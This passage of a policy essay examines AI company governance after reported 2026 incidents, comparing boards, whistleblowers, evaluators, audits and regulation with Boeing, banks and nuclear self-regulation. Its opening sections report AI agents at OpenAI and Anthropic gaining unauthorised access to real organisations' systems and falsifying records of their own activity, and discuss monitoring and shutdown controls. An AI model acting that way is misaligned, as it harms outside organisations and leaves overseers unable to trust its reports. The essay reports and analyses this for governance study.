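There is less public evidence about why the engineers missed the importance of what they saw. One possible reason is that they had no clear standard for judging it. OpenAI's May 2026 framework set measurable thresholds for hacking ability but described most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, so strange traffic could look like an ordinary technical fault. The Astra tests in August had a defined threshold, and the company reached a decision within days. The threshold may have helped, though by August everyone at OpenAI also had the recent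 incident in mind.

The agents also falsified some records of their own activity, which would have made the problem harder to recognise. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a separate monitoring system should always write the record of what an agent does.

This differs from the failure at Boeing, where employees recognised a danger and managers did not pass their warnings to the board. At OpenAI, the people who saw the first sign apparently did not know it was a warning. Even a director with full power to stop the tests would have had no reason to do so in May. It might have helped more if one person had been responsible for explaining any unauthorised behaviour within a few days, and for pausing the tests if they could not.

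Anthropic had missed signs too. It was only after OpenAI disclosed its incident that Anthropic had a reason to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and it now monitors every internal use that involves tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It was still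 writing a framework for this.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a model. The company's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop.

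The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to intervene. In the summer's incident, about two months passed between the first sign and the audit. A faster switch would have saved almost none of that time, although it could matter a lot in an emergency that people recognise at once. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

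### Employees as a check

Employees often see problems before directors do, and they can go to the public when managers ignore those problems. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

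The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop such agreements, let staff contact directors, regulators and outside experts anonymously, and tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after internal channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

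Anthropic has since adopted part of this approach. In March 2026 it published a policy against retaliation that adds ways to report breaches of its safety rules and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions could be especially useful in a case like OpenAI's, where engineers saw something odd but did not know whether it mattered.

Dissent became much more public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job, which is evidence that Anthropic tolerates some criticism.

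The evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging, though the facts are in dispute. The three safety researchers it dismissed that autumn say it used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust. Both accounts could be partly true, since giving confidential evidence to outside researchers could be a useful warning and also break the rules. The public cannot easily judge the dispute without seeing the same information.

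*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight.

### The Axios report and the reasons for silence

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

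OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The point about internal models is important because staff can connect an unreleased model to tools and use it to build the next model, and cancelling the release would not remove those dangers.

"Many employees" is imprecise, and worried staff may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But employees who own shares usually lose money when a release is late, so their doubts deserve more weight than a competitor's. The difficulties the employees described also fit the incidents that both companies have disclosed.

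Share ownership gives other employees a reason to say nothing. Someone who warns the public risks her job and savings, while everyone benefits if she is right. Secrecy also makes her warning less persuasive, because she cannot publish the test results that alarmed her, and colleagues on other projects may not have seen them.

Loyal employees can also have good reasons to keep quiet. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would help a less careful one. If she resigns, she loses access to new evidence, and her replacement may be less concerned about safety. Staying and arguing, as Hubinger has done, can be a sensible choice, though it can also become an excuse for never objecting strongly enough to risk a job.

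Employees have sometimes changed company decisions by speaking up. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days of the press reports in 2024, and the staff letter of 2023 helped return Altman to his job. Those decisions concerned employment and leadership, and in neither case did employees stop a dangerous model. Coxon resigned days before Dario Amodei called for slower progress, but the timing alone does not show that the resignation influenced Amodei.

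The strongest evidence that staff warnings can change how a company handles a model comes from routine evaluation of Astra. OpenAI's evaluators found a dangerous ability, and the company used an existing rule to interpret the finding and strengthened its safeguards before release. The evaluators didn't have to resign or speak to a journalist. But this route works only for dangers that the company has already decided to measure.

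In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. An engineer who sees something she cannot explain could raise it with someone who does not report to her manager.

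## What failures in other industries can show about AI companies

OceanGate, Boeing and Blue Bell all had poor oversight before people died. But people studied these three companies because something had already gone wrong, so the cases can't show on their own that AI companies with similar faults are heading for a disaster too.

### The selection problem

After a disaster, investigators and judges read the board's minutes and usually find something wrong. Few people read the minutes of companies that have had no disaster, so it is hard to say how many of them have the same weaknesses.

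Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of companies that had a disaster had weak boards. This is little evidence that weak boards predict disasters if 70% of all companies have them. The likelihood ratio is the share of companies with weak boards among those that had a disaster, divided by the share among those that did not. Because disasters are rare, the second share is also about 70%, so the ratio is about 80/70, or 1.14. If only 20% of all companies had weak boards, the ratio would be about 80/20, or 4.

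The table shows what this means if one company in a hundred has a disaster.

| Share of all companies with weak boards | Likelihood ratio | Risk with a weak board | Risk with a strong board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.14% | 0.67% |
| 20% | 4 | 4% | 0.25% |

Suppose 80% of the companies that had disasters had weak boards. If 70% of all companies have weak boards, those companies have 1.7 times the risk of companies with strong boards. If only 20% do, they have 16 times the risk. Someone who studies only the disasters can't distinguish between these cases, because the 80% figure is the same in both.

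Some of the faults that investigators criticise are common among AI companies. Only two of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored well for having a board risk committee. If one of the other ten had an accident, investigators could correctly criticise this weakness, even though most of its peers had the same weakness without having an accident.

Hindsight can also make the 80% figure too high. Boeing's five-minute agenda item after the Lion Air crash looks like neglect because a second aircraft crashed, but the same agenda might have looked efficient if no second crash had followed.

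The cases are still good evidence of how warnings fail to reach the board. To learn how often such failures lead to harm, researchers also have to study companies that avoided harm.

### Well-governed banks in the 2008 crisis

The banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 allows that comparison because it hit large banks all over the world at once, and researchers had data on their boards from before it began. In *The credit crisis around the globe*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) asked why some banks did so much worse than others. According to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, they studied 164 banks from 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets. The average bank's shares lost 52% between July 2007 and December 2008, but individual banks' results ranged from a loss of 99.5% to a gain of 29%.

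Beltratti and Stulz scored the banks' boards on how well they served shareholders, using features such as directors' independence, committee make-up and transparency. A high score meant good governance by conventional standards. Yet banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis, and they had been no less risky beforehand.

The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost an average of 85%, after returning 39% in 2006, while the quarter that did best lost 15%, after returning 26%. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), Beltratti and Stulz took this pattern as support for the view that banks with shareholder-friendly boards had taken risks that investors liked at the time.

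Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied whether 95 American banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. They measured how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. The median was about $500,000. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower during the crisis and return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. They found no reliable link when they used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, so the result is suggestive. But neither measure showed that closer alignment with shareholders had helped.

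The banks' chief executives apparently did not see the losses coming. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they sold their shares ahead of the crash. At the end of 2006, James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns was worth about $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld's in Lehman Brothers about $912 million. Like Stockton Rush aboard *Titan*, they misjudged the danger even though they had a great deal to lose.

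Good governance for shareholders can therefore mean more risk for everyone else. In a presentation of both studies, Stulz (2012) said there was no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk. Taxpayers bore some of that risk, since 54 of the banks in the American sample received public money from the government's rescue programme. Investors might approve if an AI company appointed more independent directors and paid its chief executive mostly in shares, but the bank studies give no reason to think these changes would make its models safer.

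This evidence is limited because both studies measured losses to shareholders, which are only a rough guide to harm to the public. An independent board might have lowered returns by acting responsibly, for instance by selling new shares at a low price to keep the bank solvent. Beltratti and Stulz also found strong evidence that thin capital and unstable short-term funding made banks fare worse, whatever their boards were like.

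One result is partly favorable to founders. In slides on their study, Beltratti and Stulz reported that banks with a large controlling owner seemed to take less risk before the crisis, though they did no better during it.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks did better in the financial crisis when their chief risk officer, the executive in charge of watching for dangers, reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. This arrangement seems to have helped, which supports giving an AI company's safety staff their own way to report to the directors.

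### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared physical harm to employees at companies that met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with harm at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Companies that just meet a forecast may well have strained to do so, because even a small miss can sharply lower the share price. eBay's share price dropped 22% when the company fell one cent short of its forecast for the last quarter of 2004.

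*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports a sample of 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records, drawn from injury records that the safety agency OSHA collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the injury rate was still 5% to 15% higher.

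Injuries rose where companies cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more, which can mean faster work or longer hours. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) describes a weaker link in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In these situations, unions, states and government customers made injuries harder for managers to ignore.

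This evidence fits the premise that investors reward speed. The effect is modest, as it was among New York garages that test vehicle emissions. The evidence has also become more relevant to AI, because SpaceX and Anthropic are now listed companies and have to worry about analysts' forecasts.

Attention from analysts can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak. Both findings could be true if outside scrutiny generally makes managers more careful, but they are tempted to cut corners when a target is just within reach. Going public could therefore make an AI company either more or less careful.

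### How nuclear operators came to police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying regulations was not enough and told the industry to enforce its own standards. The companies that ran nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the institute's teams evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the law required. The institute also studied faults at individual plants and warned other plants that could have the same ones. It had no legal authority over its members and relied on peer pressure.

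That pressure extended to chief executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), they had to attend a meeting about the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants had to explain themselves to the others. Michael Morris, the chairman of one large power company, said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also inspecting the plants.

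The two together did not catch everything. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) cites the NRC's estimate that the incident came closer to a meltdown than any other at an American reactor since Three Mile Island.

Operators took INPO's inspections seriously partly because they shared a reputation. They believed that one accident could ruin them all, and the reaction to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan supported that belief. The reaction stalled an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and hastened the end of nuclear power in Germany.

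Insurance also gave reactor owners a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) explain in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the Price-Anderson Act required about $660 million of cover for damage outside a plant. Part of that came from charges that all owners would have to pay after an accident, so each could lose money through another's carelessness. INPO also gave its evaluations to an insurer the operators had set up, and Camacho reports that insurers still refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

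The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulator. The NRC could fine an operator or refuse a licence, and its inspectors had access to INPO's reports. Operators also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because much of what made a plant safer also kept it running, and an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million even when the cause is simple.

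AI companies meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident could turn the public against every plant | Partly met: customers can move to a rival |
| Shared insurance | All reactor owners pay after a major accident | Not met |
| Regulator | Licenses and inspects every plant | Weakly met: new laws and small fines |
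| Safety that pays | Fewer costly shutdowns | Met for reliability, much less for harm to strangers |
| Few members | 26 companies at 66 sites | Met: only a handful at the frontier |

The comparison with nuclear power is probably weakest on reputation. Nuclear plant operators mostly sold power in their own regions, so they gained little when another operator's reputation suffered. AI companies, however, compete for the same customers. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter when OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public, so an accident at one company need not hurt its rivals. A disaster that killed many people might hurt them all, because governments could restrict every developer.

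Companies that do not feel they share a fate may not join a shared safety programme, as newcomers to nuclear power show. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. A former NRC official told him that new firms are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they have not yet seen its benefits. A successful industry institute can also weaken the regulator that helped it succeed. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by praising the industry's own safety culture.

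After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered creating a body like INPO for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the obstacles the commission saw: drilling had more companies and more varied technology than nuclear power, and there were fears for trade secrets. AI has fewer companies than offshore drilling, but their secrets are at least as valuable. According to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010), the commission's staff wanted the new body to carry out audits, impose sanctions and stay independent of the industry's lobbyists. Some commissioners thought membership might have to be compulsory.

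Leading AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that such groups can reduce risk by using the companies' own expertise. To match the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the forum would have to inspect its members and hold their chief executives accountable for the results. Secrecy would help members to be candid, but it could also keep safety problems from the public. The US Government Accountability Office found about twelve cases in two years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private.

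### How far the analogy holds

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology. Hatz argues that a difference between the two can be instructive because it can show which policies will not transfer. This is a reply to critics, who often say that the two differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz also repeats the warning that nuclear history is a single case with a biased record.

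AI companies can learn from other industries that boards miss dangers and that inspection by peers is a remedy. The first lesson applies well in several respects. An AI company's directors depend on managers for information, as Boeing's and Blue Bell's did. Investors may reward risks that look profitable, as they did at banks in 2006, and outsiders can suffer when those risks go wrong.

AI companies have no agreed test for whether people could lose control of a model, whereas Blue Bell had a laboratory test for listeria and INPO can count emergency shutdowns. OpenAI's levels for that danger were mostly exploratory in May 2026. Directors would find such a danger easier to miss than listeria, which strengthens the warning from Blue Bell. Inspectors would also struggle to grade companies on it, which weakens the case for inspections like INPO's.

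Fast product cycles make it harder for both inspectors and directors to keep up. At the doubling rate that METR found, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow nineteenfold in the 17 months between INPO's visits, so inspectors would return to a very different technology. Boeing's directors had seven years to ask about safety between the choice of the new engines and the first crash, while an AI company's board may have weeks.

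The analogy is weaker because AI has so far had few accidents to learn from, whereas Caskey and Ozel could compare thousands of injuries. Near misses are a partial substitute. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, which is the kind of learning that INPO's warnings encourage. But experience does not guarantee improvement. Stulz reports that for each percentage point a large bank lost in the 1998 financial crisis, it tended to lose another in the crisis ten years later.

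The case for relying on peer inspection is weaker in AI than in nuclear power, because AI's regulators are new, while INPO, the nuclear industry's peer inspection body, had an established regulator behind it. California's maximum fine for a breach is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The most serious difference between AI and these other industries is that the harm may be irreversible. The nuclear industry reformed itself after an accident it survived, and regulators could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once thieves had copied it. The analogy is therefore a weaker guide to how reform happens, because waiting for a first disaster may be too late. But the possibility of irreversible harm also means that weaker evidence can justify precautions. In the invented example where most companies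 have weak boards, the risk is 1.14% for a company with a weak board, compared with 0.67% for one without. An ice cream maker might reasonably ignore that difference, but removing it would be very valuable if the disaster could kill millions of people.

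## Outside checks on company decisions

INPO's inspections of nuclear plants worked partly because a government regulator backed them. Some critics of AI companies go further and argue that nothing inside a company can control catastrophic risk for long, so outsiders with legal power must control it.

### The case against self-governance

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) drew five lessons and a "dire warning" from the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal. According to Board Agenda, Tallarita thinks independent directors are not enough, because a director with no stake in profit still needs a reason to pursue the social goal. Outside scrutiny of the board's decisions might provide that reason. He knows of no company structure that reliably keeps out the profit motive. He warns that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for even a cautious board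 to "pull the plug". He accepts that good corporate governance can help until governments take over.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman, reached a similar view in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board* (2024). Time quotes their prediction that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when there are immense profits to be made.

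The defeat of OpenAI's board does not prove that every board would lose, but the case for outside checks does not rest entirely on that example. Even a perfect board could not stop rival companies from racing to build AGI. A wise and powerful board would also still be a few private people deciding what risks everyone else should run. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that company structures are "extremely illegitimate" as a way of governing AGI.

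### Are governments too slow?

The usual reply is that governments lack the speed and expertise to do better. Some legislators partly agree. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They still wanted governments to act, but thought progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

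A few weeks earlier, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The lawmakers, however, were looking to the companies to act.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and supervise private oversight bodies, which AI developers could choose to join. The body would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it wrongfully harms) when customers caused harm by misusing its models.

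Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models. Legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly, and he notes that several would have missed the first reasoning models. Oversight of a company could also cover its research practices and the models that only its staff use. The bodies could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

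Several bodies would compete, which Ball thinks would reveal the best methods. But competition among New York's emissions-testing garages led them to pass more cars that should have failed, and AI developers would also choose which body examines them. Ball includes safeguards against bodies competing to lower their standards, and the government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation. However, the government would need to know enough about AI to tell a lax body from an efficient one, and the proposal is partly a response to governments' lack of that knowledge. A reckless developer could also decline to join and accept the risk of lawsuits.

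### Evaluators inside the company

Outside checks differ in what the checkers can see, who appoints and pays them, what they can force a company to do, and how fast they can act. Embedded evaluators can see a lot but can force a company to do little.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

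Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but it chose the evaluators itself.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. This last criticism is the most serious, because Anthropic could end METR's role over an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing one.

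### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had been studying Anthropic since August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

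METR published its results on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

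That reason is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI would make the race more dangerous. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the public cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

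*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

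Even so, METR found something the public could not have discovered. In August, Anthropic had published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of the report. It considered a true figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

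The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence but does not prove it.

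An earlier review is clearer evidence that criticism can improve what a company publishes. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

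Evaluators also face a problem that better access would not solve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators of this danger have to rely on judgment, unlike accountants, who can check a figure against a rule. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can disagree and develop better standards. Redactions on the scale of Anthropic's make both much harder.

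Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, though they would need experts to interpret it and would have to prevent leaks.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of later federal legislation.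 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Deadlines were added to the accord on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

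The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and the auditors apply rules that the companies did not write. An AI company that disliked its safety auditor's findings could apparently replace the auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law.

An audit's effect will depend largely on who receives the findings. At OpenAI, they could go to a safety committee with the power to halt a release. Directors at Meta and SpaceX could object after reading the same findings, but the founders could replace them. An audit might still have an effect at those companies if the auditor published a summary, because customers, employees and regulators would then know that the founder had overruled a warning.

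### What regulators can order

The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $2 billion.

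The Commission may first use these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after the break-ins by their AI agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

That would be about five months after OpenAI's audit uncovered its incident. At the doubling rate METR found, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 2.4 times in that period. The Commission would be investigating the containment of models the companies had already replaced.

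Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU could keep a dangerous model off the European market but could do little while the developer was still testing it, which is when these incidents happened.

The Act may also affect directors indirectly. Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that it does not regulate boards but creates an expectation that companies will assess risks in advance and keep decisions traceable. Judges would have less reason to give their usual deference to a director who never asked for the assessments the Act requires.

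American states have not gone as far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose information about their most capable models, but Just Security notes that neither law lets regulators halt a release or requires substantive precautions.

SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it would have helped little with OpenAI's incident, which the company took about two months to recognise.

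The whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 may do more. They forbid developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, so a warning can reach the board without every layer of management having to pass it on. But the provisions do not cover every employee, and they do not protect someone who takes evidence to a journalist or an outside researcher. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, had no equivalent provisions, so employees there had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

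Congress could replace both state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. The law would override state law only on the safety functions it covered, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. Those safety functions are the main subject of both state laws, so the public would gain only if the federal rules were stricter.

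### Liability for harm to outsiders

A regulator has to notice a danger before acting on it. Liability can make a company careful even about dangers no regulator has noticed, because the company knows it will have to pay if they cause harm.

Liability works well only when the company can afford to pay for the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point at a company worth $500 billion. If the accident would do $300 billion of damage, the precaution is worth $3 billion to the public (0.01 × $300 billion), and a company that expected to pay in full would spend up to the same amount. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, the precaution is worth $100 billion to the public, but the company would spend only up to $5 billion because it can lose no more than $500 billion.

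The company would still take some precautions, but far fewer than the public needs. Its actual incentives are probably weaker, because victims have to prove that its model caused their losses and that the company was at fault, and a lawsuit can take years. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, as it does for nuclear accidents, but no insurer could cover trillions of dollars.

Judging by these figures, protecting developers from lawsuits over misuse, as Ball proposes, removes a useful incentive to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. It removes much less incentive to prevent the worst disasters, where the threat of a lawsuit was already weak. The trade therefore makes most sense for the gravest harms, which Ball mainly wants to prevent, provided that the private bodies actually enforce a higher standard.

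Outsiders have even less legal recourse against directors than against companies. Directors owe their oversight duty to the company, and an injured outsider would normally have to show that a director personally took part in the wrongdoing. Public benefit status adds little, since the public cannot sue to enforce it. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the status gave directors "a flexibility, not a mandate".

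### Which part of the problem each check addresses

| Check | What the checker can see | Who appoints and pays | What it can force a company to do | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Much internal data, but not everything | The company appoints; METR took no payment for its assessment | Nothing | Weeks |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet clear | The company | Nothing | Companies must hire them by December 31, 2026 |
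| California and New York | Published safety policies, test summaries and incident reports | The state | Disclose information and pay fines | Days for incident reports, longer for fines |
| European Commission | Company information and the models themselves | The EU | Keep a model off the European market and pay large fines | Months |
| Liability lawsuits | Internal records, if a case gets far enough | Victims sue; the state provides the court | Pay damages | Years |

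Evaluators, auditors and disclosure laws can give people who could overrule executives the information they lack. But they do little to stop one person from deciding alone, since a founder can read a critical report and release the model anyway. The Commission's power to restrict a model does limit that person's control, because it lets someone outside the company refuse. Liability can make companies pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise bear.

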